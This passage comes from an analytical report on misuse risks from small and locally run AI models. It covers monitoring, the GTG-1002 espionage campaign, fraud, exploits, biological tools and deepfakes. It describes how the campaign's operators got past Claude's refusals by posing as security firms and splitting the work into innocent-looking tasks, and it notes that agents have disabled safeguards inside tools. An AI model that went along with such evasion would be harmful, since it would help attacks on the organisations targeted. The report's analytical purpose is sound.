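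If someone misuses one of these servers, there may be nobody to contact. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. No one can switch off a computer in somebody's home the way a cloud company can switch off a customer's server.

### What monitoring found in the GTG-1002 case

Logs were most clearly useful in a case where refusals failed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

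The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They chose the targets themselves and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. To get past Claude's refusals, they claimed to work for legitimate security companies and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent on their own.

A filter that judges one request at a time could easily miss this campaign, but the logs contained the whole pattern of thousands of requests at peak, several per second, over a long period. That sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, which strengthened the safeguards applied to later customers.

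Monitoring didn't prevent the campaign, since some intrusions had already succeeded. The account also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. But Anthropic admits that Claude was fooled, and it plausibly explains how the logs compensated for that.

If GTG-1002 had run the model on a third-party host, detection would have depended on whether the host kept logs and looked for this kind of pattern. If it had used its own servers, no AI company would have had a record of the activity. The targets could still have noticed the break-ins, because their own security systems can detect network scans and stolen passwords whichever model the attacker uses. But each target would have seen only the attack on itself, and nobody would have had a single log linking the roughly 30 targets. Even if the group had been discovered, it could have kept using the model.

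A small model might not have been able to carry out the operation, and this volume of work would probably have needed more than a laptop. The group chose Claude even though Anthropic could monitor it. Perhaps no private model was good enough in 2025, or the group underestimated the risk of being caught.

Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The law firm warns that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

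If criminals move to private models, published cases will overstate how much they rely on frontier services, because nobody keeps comparable records for private models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the first systematic study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run malicious services on these models. A lack of documented attacks with small local models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

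Account checks on commercial services have gaps too. Verifying a customer's identity doesn't stop someone else from using that customer's stolen access key. In September 2026, Anthropic described how attackers stole access keys for AI services from companies they had broken into, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Private use with safeguards

The logs that exposed GTG-1002 can also leak to people who shouldn't read them. Most users presumably have no harmful purpose, and for them, moving to a local model removes that risk and adds little danger to anyone else.

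A company may also watch its own model more closely than the developer would. It knows which employee sent a request and what that person's job is, so it can tell that an accountant has no reason to scan another firm's network. Anthropic's investigators had to judge whether GTG-1002's operators really worked for security companies, whereas an employer already knows who its own staff are. This protection depends on the employer being honest, because a criminal group that runs a model on its own server won't report its own misuse.

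Operating-system makers can protect people who never think about safeguards. Apple and Google both do this for the small models they build into their products. The arrangements described below come from the two companies' 2025 developer documentation and may have changed since.

Apple lets apps use its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. The framework checks prompts and responses, and returns an error to the app when it detects unsafe content. Apple's acceptable-use requirements forbid app developers from bypassing these checks. Apple changes the model through operating-system updates, so it can correct a fault on many phones without asking each user to find and download a new version.

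Google provides Gemini Nano to Android apps through a system service called AICore, which includes safety checks and manages updates to the model. AICore keeps no record of a request or its answer after processing them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI applies to web developers who use the model built into Chrome.

Apple and Google therefore provide filtering and correction without the central logs that exposed GTG-1002. Someone who repeatedly uses a built-in model to write fraudulent e-mails may trigger the filter each time, but neither company will have a history of the attempts. The filters also cover only the built-in models, so the same person can avoid them by installing a modified 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

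## How much dangerous capability fits in a small general-purpose model

When a model runs on a laptop with its refusals removed, the main limit on the damage it can do is its ability, which varies by type of harm. Models of about 7 billion parameters already write persuasive messages, but there is little evidence that small models can carry out long cyberattacks on their own. Tests of whether models can give expert scientific help have mostly covered frontier models.

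### The case for less danger

The argument that small models are safer starts from the fact that few people have the skills for the worst misuse, such as breaking into a well-defended network or making a biological weapon. AI models that could help with such things tend to be closed at first. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023 and has consistently found the strongest ones to be closed, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Defenders therefore have months to prepare before a similar skill reaches a model that anyone can download, and longer before it reaches one that fits on a laptop. Criminals don't need AI for the things small models can do today, such as writing a fraudulent e-mail.

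This argument is weak because it treats "small" as a fixed level of ability. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, compares two models of nearly the same size on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model from July 2023 scored about 15%, and an 8-billion-parameter Granite model from May 2026 scored 93%. How long the argument holds therefore depends on how fast small models gain the abilities of larger ones.

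### How quickly the required size falls

The tenfold fall in a year that Puri reports is in the model size required for an average score of 35%, one of five scores he chose between 30% and 50%. For each score, he found all the open models that had beaten it by a given date and took the 25th percentile of their sizes as the required size. That size fell for all five scores, and Puri saw similar trends on each of the six tests separately.

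The study is dated January 2026, but its web references are from May 2025, so the year in question is probably 2024–25. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so the curves describe abilities well below today's frontier. Using a percentile may also exaggerate the trend. If hundreds of people upload modified versions of one good 8-billion-parameter model, the 25th percentile falls even though only one model was new.

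If the required size halves at regular intervals, then

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/*d*</sup>

where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the size needed today, *N*(*t*) is the size needed after *t* months, and *d* is the halving time in months (not damage, as in the earlier formula). A tenfold fall in 12 months gives a *d* of 12 / log<sub>2</sub>(10), or about 3.6 months.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in an open model with a trillion parameters. The table shows how long the ability would take to reach models with 30 billion parameters, Puri's limit for a small model, and 8 billion, the most common size among the modified models on Hugging Face. The two longer halving times are assumptions included for comparison.

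| Halving time | Until 30 billion parameters are enough | Until 8 billion are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| 12 months | 61 months | 84 months |

The formula can't hold indefinitely. If the number of parameters needed for an ability halves every 3.6 months, an ability that needs 100 billion today would need only about a million in five years. The 28-million-parameter model mentioned earlier is far larger than that, and it only writes the opening words of an answer.

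The halving time also depends on the test, according to scores collected by Epoch AI, an American research organisation that tracks AI progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That August, Hunyuan-4B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent with about an eighth of the parameters, scored 61%. These two scores alone imply a halving time of about two months. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and the DeepSeek student 74%, so someone who replaced the larger model with the smaller one would have lost a good deal of capability.

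### How far behind small models are

A different way to measure the trend is to ask how long ago the best model in the world was as good as a given small one. Epoch AI did this in August 2025 for models that run on one top gaming graphics card, such as the RTX 5090. They matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, a model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. (At 32 billion parameters it is slightly too large to be small by Puri's definition.)

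Most newer estimates cover the best open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI has published several using an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* also lists one for cyber skills alone. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and compared the models with ten security professionals.

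| Estimate | Models | Ability | Months behind the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Those that fit on one gaming card | General | 6–12 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight, any size | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight, any size | General | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
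| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Only the first row covers models that an ordinary person could run at home. The leading open models can be much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, about 90 times as many as the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1,400 GB. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent enough hardware for it, but it won't run on a laptop.

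Even the first row may be too favourable to small models. Epoch AI warns that their developers are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of small models, the lag on a gaming card would be one to two years. However, the post also mentions that private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often reach these models through third-party hosts, which may run them badly.

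Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, objects that these comparisons use a very simple setup, in which a model gets a command line and a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work inside richer coding programs. The lag that users experience may therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

### Fraud and persuasion

Puri used four real cases to estimate how much computing power an attacker would need.

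| Campaign | Real case | What the simulated models produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted e-mail fraud | Ubiquiti, a network equipment company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 e-mails over 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | About 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts over 15–30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone scams of 2023 | A spoken reply to the victim within 1–2 seconds |
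| Sexual images for blackmail | DeepNude, an app of 2019 | About 100,000 images |

Puri measured the computing needed for each piece of text, speech or imagery, assuming language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. He then varied the size of the campaigns at random and widened the results tenfold in both directions to allow for what he might have missed. A single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, or a single V100, an older data-centre chip, could handle much of the resulting range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the upper estimates for all four campaigns.

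Arithmetic confirms this for the text campaigns. The largest e-mail campaign consists of 25,000 messages of up to 500 tokens each, or at most 12.5 million tokens in total. The graphics card in the earlier cost example generates 150 tokens per second, so it could generate them all within about 23 hours.

Puri also claims that five ordinary uses of AI, from protein research to call-centre transcription, each need more computing than any of the campaigns. This can't be true of the call centre, which by his figures needs at most 10<sup>14</sup> operations a day. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so even the smallest version of the disinformation campaign (50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model) takes about 10<sup>16</sup>. Puri is still right that a limit on computing power tight enough to stop the campaigns would also stop some legitimate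 research, because the protein research needs about as much computing as the larger disinformation campaigns.

The simulation measured only computing. Puri sent no e-mails to volunteers, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns. The e-mail simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls accounts inside the company, and getting that access may be the hardest part of the fraud. The thieves who robbed Ubiquiti in 2015 did so without a modern language model, so a small model would mostly have saved them writing time. The voice and image campaigns use single-purpose models, so they are weaker evidence about general-purpose ones.

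A 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Puri cites, provides better evidence on quality. Some open models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. The experiment used single messages, and increases in model size brought diminishing returns. Puri also cites research in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted fraud e-mails as convincing as those of human experts. He notes that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters now rank above Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. This argument is weaker because a model can win votes for pleasant conversation without being good at fraud.

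If a small model's messages fool as many people as a frontier model's, an attacker can switch to the small model without losing effectiveness and avoid the filters and logs. The argument that small models are less dangerous then fails for this kind of misuse. A more capable model probably does better at long frauds, which require researching a victim and keeping a false story consistent over weeks of conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only single messages.

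Crime figures don't show how much small models already contribute to crime. The FBI put 2023 losses from business e-mail fraud at $2.9 billion, but reports of such attacks rarely identify the model used, and many attackers may not have used one.

### Finding software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic first gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix important systems before similar models became widely available. Within days, there were reports that small open models could do much the same.

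The main test is in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, where he concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. This conclusion suits the business of his company, AISLE, which sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using models from various developers. He has published the full transcripts, so others can check them.

Fort chose two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. He extracted the faulty code and asked the models to assess it. For FreeBSD, he also explained where the program's input came from. At a reader's suggestion, he later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code to see whether they would recognise it as safe.

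| Model | Parameters | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | Found | Missed | 0 of 3 runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Found | Partly found | Not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Found | Missed, and called the code robust | 2 of 3 runs |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Found | Partly found | 0 of 3 runs |
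| Kimi K2 | About a trillion | Found | Mostly found | 0 of 3 runs |

All eight models that Fort tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, the only clearly small one. GPT-OSS-20b missed the subtler OpenBSD flaw, while GPT-OSS-120b found both. Fort emphasises that GPT-OSS-120b uses just 5.1 billion parameters at a time, but it has 120 billion in total, so it isn't a small model.

The models had much more help than Mythos Preview, because they didn't have to search a whole operating system for the few lines worth examining. GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three runs, which suggests that it would struggle with such a search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them seriously flawed. A model that finds all five but also wrongly flags one sound function in ten produces about 1,000 false alarms, so somebody has to check about 200 functions for every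 real flaw. A well-designed system could filter out many false alarms, as Fort argues, but his test didn't include such a system.

Fort also told the models which of the usual protections were missing and asked how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible outlines, but none came up with the method Mythos Preview had devised to deliver its attack. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort didn't test.

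The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites two studies as evidence that even small open models can reproduce most of the analyses, but only Fort's supports that claim. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading closed models, so it isn't evidence about small ones.

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes a more realistic test that used a complete program. Eight models were asked to rediscover 15 already repaired flaws in Fider, a small web application. They could read the whole program and write test scripts, working inside software from the authors' security company, Hacktron. Open-weight models came close to the best frontier models, but the comparison was not about small models. Hacktron wanted an alternative in case a frontier model became subject to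 export controls or its developer quietly limited its security work. This makes Hacktron one of the few companies to cite restrictions as a reason to consider switching models, although the test does not show that it switched.

### Building exploits and running long attacks

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. In a July 2026 test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 slightly outperformed Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw. But Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media in *More Mythos-like models are coming* that exploits set Mythos apart and that "nothing open-weight is close to that."

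Dennison's assessment soon looked less secure. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't reached users yet. Each fix showed where the flaw was, so GLM-5.3, like Fort's models, had a large hint. The leading closed models also remain well ahead on exploits in general. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in part of Chrome, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

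A full attack involves many such steps. AISI tests this by having models attack simulated company networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. On 70 separate, narrower tasks, it matched models only four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did relatively worse on the long attack. It equalled Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than the best closed models even when it came out.

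AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its simulated networks also lack active defenders, so the results may overstate what any of these models could do against a company that actively defends its network.

The evaluation company Vals found the same widening gap later in 2026, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Across two simulated attacks, a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model 81%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model 27. Each attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model, so an attacker using DeepSeek could afford to fail several times.

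These are all leading open-weight models, and none of the tests included a model small enough to run on a laptop. If these large models fall further behind as attacks get longer, small ones probably do too. This is an inference, but it is consistent with GTG-1002's choice of Claude for its espionage campaign.

### Expert scientific help

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These results don't show how small a model can be and still have the same abilities.

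Science benchmarks suggest that small models contain a fair amount of scientific knowledge. In scores collected by Epoch AI, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, a Microsoft model with about 15 billion parameters, got 69% on GPQA Diamond in April 2025, compared with 31% for GPT-4 in June 2023. But GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, whereas a model asked why an experiment failed has to produce the possible explanations itself. Someone with little training also needs a model that is right nearly every time, since they can't tell which answers are wrong.

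A test of this risk would give some novices a small model, others a frontier model and a third group only a search engine, then compare their performance on harmless laboratory tasks. Even good advice leaves practical obstacles, and Puri notes that a person with a design for a virus would still need a laboratory to make it. Specialised biological design models can also be small, but they serve a different purpose from a model that explains and advises.

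### Why a gap may persist

Small models may stay behind larger ones partly because they can store fewer facts. Reasoning alone can't supply an arbitrary detail, such as the default password of an old industrial controller, so a model must either have it in its parameters or look it up. Hunyuan-4B's results fit this explanation, since it did well on a narrow set of difficult questions and badly on a broad one. Web access can make up for some of a small model's missing knowledge, but the model still has to identify what to look up, and the websites it visits can record its requests.

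Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a model completes each step of an attack with probability *r*, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing *n* steps is *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. Over 32 steps, a model that succeeds 99% of the time at each step finishes 72% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 90% only 3%. Real models can notice a mistake and try again, so the formula is too pessimistic, but it explains how two models with similar scores on short tasks can differ greatly on a long one. AISI can't tell whether the open models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

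Better software around the model could narrow both gaps. Dennison found that the largest differences in Semgrep's tests were between a model given only a prompt and a model run inside a program that directed it to the right code. But frontier models can use such programs too, so a small model that improves this way doesn't necessarily catch up.

The best closed models also keep improving. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models 8 points behind on average in 2026, which is almost seven months of progress at that rate, but it gives their lag as four months. The two figures can differ if progress is uneven, because the lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, and closed models may have improved sharply since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb,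 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

A steady lag between small models and the frontier limits some harms more than others. Once small models can write a fraudulent e-mail that fools its reader, further progress at the frontier doesn't take that ability away. With software flaws, defenders can use a stronger model to find and repair a flaw before weaker models can exploit it. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk to 4 to 7 months. Defenders also have to get the repairs installed within that time, and the Firefox exploits worked because users hadn't yet received the fixes.

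## Small models built for one purpose

A small general-purpose model has to fit every subject into a few billion parameters, while a single-purpose model can use all of them for one job. A small model trained only on proteins, pictures or speech may do that job better than a general model many times its size. How dangerous a single-purpose model is depends mainly on what it learned from its training data.

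A small specialized model can train on far more data from its field than a much larger general model does. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a model of DNA, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, each one letter of genetic code. Llama 3.1 405B, a general model 58 times as large, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If one in every thousand of those was a DNA letter, which is probably generous, Llama trained on 15 billion letters of DNA, and Evo 2 trained on 160 times as many.

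### Models of DNA and proteins

The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, developed Evo 2 with its partners. Evo 2 models DNA, and the ESM models do the same for proteins. Most figures in the table come from Brixi, Durrant and colleagues' *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The compute figure for ESMC 6B comes from AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, and the one for the smaller Evo 2 is an estimate based on its parameter count and number of training tokens.

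| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Subject | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | DNA | Open |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | About 1.0 × 10²³ | DNA | Open |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Proteins | Closed |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | 2.37 × 10²³ | Proteins | Open |
| Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison | 405 billion | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | General | Open |

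All four biological models are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, ESMC 6B by a factor of about 42, so catching them would require a lower threshold for biology. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts what such tools can do. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* suggests that the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does. Most of the models in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

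Evo 2 estimates how likely a stretch of DNA is. A mutation that makes the sequence much less likely is often harmful, so the estimate can help doctors interpret variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Brixi and colleagues also used the model to generate DNA sequences about 600,000 letters long, the length of a very small bacterial genome. Nearly 70% of the genes in them resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the previous Evo model. The researchers checked these sequences with other software, which can't show that a cell would survive with them.

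Evo 2 shows that a large model can lack a dangerous ability when the relevant data are left out of its training. Its developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. The model has 40 billion parameters and does well on many other kinds of DNA, but its estimates had no correlation with measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. When testers tried to make it write such proteins, the results were effectively random.

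Kletz would have recognised this as reducing the hazard instead of guarding against it. Unlike a tank of cyclohexane removed from a plant, though, an ability left out of a model can come back without anyone noticing. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around the exclusion, and anyone can download the weights.

Protein models also now need fewer parameters for the same performance. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMC models, which have at most 6 billion parameters, match or beat much larger protein models of the previous generation at predicting which parts of a protein lie close together once it has folded. Biohub, the American research organisation that develops the models, chose the comparison.

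Biohub (2026) used ESMFold2, a design model that works with ESMC, to design proteins meant to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the compact designs attached, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. Biohub says the computer search took days, whereas finding a single candidate for a treatment typically takes three to four years. With success rates this high, a team needs to make and test far fewer candidates, but it still needs a laboratory.

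### What the assessments found

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to rate these tools systematically in their Global Risk Index. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the assessors found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They selected 57 of the most advanced and gave each a composite score based on its possible misuses, its maturity and how easy it was to get.

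RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives 13 of the 57 tools its highest rating for concern, lists another 15 for case-by-case follow-up, and recommends no immediate action on the other 29. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the tools with the highest rating are open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

The resulting 23% applies only to the 57 leading tools that the assessors rated, though people sometimes repeat it as if it applied to biological AI in general. The assessors left the other 1,074 tools unrated. The scores are based on what somebody might do with a tool, not on cases of misuse.

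Epoch AI covered more models in less depth, with a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguards, and the share falls to 1.4% when frontier language models are excluded. Software extracted most of the information from research papers. People then checked every model for which the software had reported a safeguard, but not all of those for which it had reported none, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Some of the safeguards in the database may be easy to remove.

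The term "open" can be used loosely. In the same database, about 58% of the models come with the code to run them, but only 23% come with the weights. Someone with the code but not the weights must train the model again. This is hard for a beginner but often a modest job for a specialist, since many of these models are small and 46% of the developers' entries include the training data. Just 3.8% of the models are available only through an online interface that the developer could monitor.

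Biological tools therefore don't fit the first step of the claim very well. University researchers wrote most of them, and scientists have long downloaded them and run them on their own machines, so no customer had to leave Anthropic or OpenAI to use them. Restrictions on frontier models could still affect people who need a language model's help to use the tools.

### The toxic molecules of 2022

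The best-known demonstration with a chemical model came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses machine learning to look for drugs. Its software proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on the security risks of new technology, the company's scientists had the software look for toxic molecules instead. They hadn't considered this kind of misuse before the conference invited them.

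Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). In under six hours on one of the company's servers, the software listed about 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new. The company didn't make any of them.

The program was specialised, not a frontier language model, so the experiment is good evidence that a harmful search can take few resources. It is much weaker evidence about weapons. The scores were predictions, and some of the new molecules may be less toxic than predicted, fall apart quickly or be impossible to make. Rediscovering the known agents on the list by computer does not make them easier to produce, since a person would still need the ingredients, the equipment and the skill to survive the work.

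In biology, design is a further obstacle. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, finds that current models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. A protein that sticks to one target, as Biohub's do, is far simpler to design than a virus that has to infect people and spread.

### Pictures and voices

Synthetic pictures don't have this obstacle, because the model's output is already the finished product. According to Puri, the 2019 app DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, used a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image model. He adds that copies still circulate and contribute to sexual blackmail.

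Sensity, a company that detects synthetic media, reported in *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) that users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. The bot ran on DeepNude's software. This case shows that abuse on this scale did not require a frontier model. It doesn't show which models produce most of today's images, because newer image generators are larger and more realistic.

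Puri also mentions an FBI warning of a "global sextortion crisis". But blackmailers often use real pictures that victims sent them, so the total number of blackmail cases would be a bad measure of how many involve synthetic pictures.

In one experiment that Puri cites, people identified fake faces from StyleGAN2, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. People also detected synthetic speech about 60% of the time in samples from lightweight models such as MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters. MelGAN handles only the last stage of speech synthesis, turning a description of the sound into audio, so a complete voice-cloning system is larger, though it can still be small compared with language models.

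Figures on how common voice fraud has become are poor. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, 25% of American adults said that they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew somebody who had. The second half of that question inflates the answer. If everyone would hear about a scam that reached any of 20 friends and relatives, a quarter of adults would say yes when scammers had reached only about 1.4% of them:

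1 − (1 − 0.014)²¹ ≈ 0.25

McAfee sells protection against such scams, and a person who gets a strange call can't easily tell whether a model made the voice. The survey suggests that the scams were no longer rare in 2023 but gives little idea of the losses.

A better language model might help a fraudulent phone caller answer the victim's questions, but a caller who reads from a script doesn't need one. Generated intimate images can cause harm as soon as somebody shares them, and a bigger model adds little except realism.

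### Small models for cyber security

Specialisation has achieved less in cyber security, at least on the published tests. In April 2025 Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it had trained further on security texts. In its technical report, Cisco says the model matched Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini on some security tests. That is a good result for a model of its size, but neither of those two was among the most capable models at the time.

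The tests also had little to do with breaking into a network. In one, the model had to read the description of a software flaw and name the general type of weakness behind it. This would help an analyst sort thousands of reports and might help an attacker choose which flaw to look at first, but it wouldn't give either of them a working exploit.

An attack requires programming, knowledge of many different systems and the ability to change plans after a failure. No single kind of training data covers all of this the way protein sequences cover proteins, which is probably why specialisation helps less. The exploits and long simulated attacks in the previous section came from large general models. A small specialist model might still do one step very well, such as ranking suspicious pieces of code, while a person or a bigger model does the rest.

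### General agents that operate specialised tools

Most people can't operate a protein model. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a user often has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, type commands, write scripts and interpret technical output. An AI agent, a language model that can plan and run other software, could take over much of this work. The brief warns that agents could let less skilled people use abilities that already exist, and could also help experts design things that were previously out of reach.

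In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models, some closed and some open-weight. The agents first had to pick a suitable tool for each of 61 tasks. They answered every question both with and without a list of 53 tools, and the researchers ran everything three times.

On questions that described a function, such as designing a protein, many models scored around 80%. All of them did worse when the question described a goal and left them to work out which function it required. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything did worse too. The two sets contained different questions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the added context alone.

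The researchers then gave the agents two real tools. One predicts which mutations might help a virus escape antibodies. The agents had to use the other, ESM3, to redesign a protein while keeping its essential parts. Agents completed both kinds of task, though most didn't succeed every time. They often failed through ordinary mistakes in handling data or working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, which suggests that even an expert can't easily predict what an agent needs to be told.

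These were simple computer exercises. The researchers scored the agents' steps but never tested whether a redesigned protein would work, so an agent could pass with a useless design. Still, the agents did some of the work that normally requires training, which weakens the objection that only experts can use specialised tools.

Agents weaken the objection about laboratory skill much less. Suppose a project succeeds only if somebody runs the tool properly, the design works and somebody manages to make it, and the chances of these are, for illustration, 10%, 30% and 5%. The overall chance is 0.15%. An agent that raises the first chance to 80% raises the overall chance to 1.2%, which is eight times higher but still low, because making the design is as hard as before. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents could eventually help with laboratory work too, by troubleshooting experiments or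 sending work to automated laboratories.

Making a fake nude takes only a small image model, and designing a protein takes a specialised one with the right data. The general skill of choosing tools, connecting them and recovering from errors seems to depend more on large models, as do long cyberattacks. Lee, Worland and colleagues didn't test any agent small enough to show how much of this skill a model running on a laptop could have.

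Restrictions on frontier models can't withdraw a biological tool that people have already downloaded, but they can make it harder for a beginner to find an AI agent that can run it well. In the RAND study, closed models often refused tasks involving viral proteins, or an outside filter blocked the requests. Safeguards inside the tools are a weak substitute. The Forum reports experiments in which agents could ignore, bypass or disable them. If an open-weight agent becomes good enough to do the same work, the user can have both the tool and the expertise without any company seeing the request.

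## What laws based on training compute leave out

The strictest duties in the EU's and California's AI laws apply to models trained with an enormous amount of compute, and small models rarely reach those thresholds. The EU also has a lower threshold that many small models exceed, but its duties mostly concern documentation and copyright. Distillation makes it easier to stay under the EU thresholds, because EU guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

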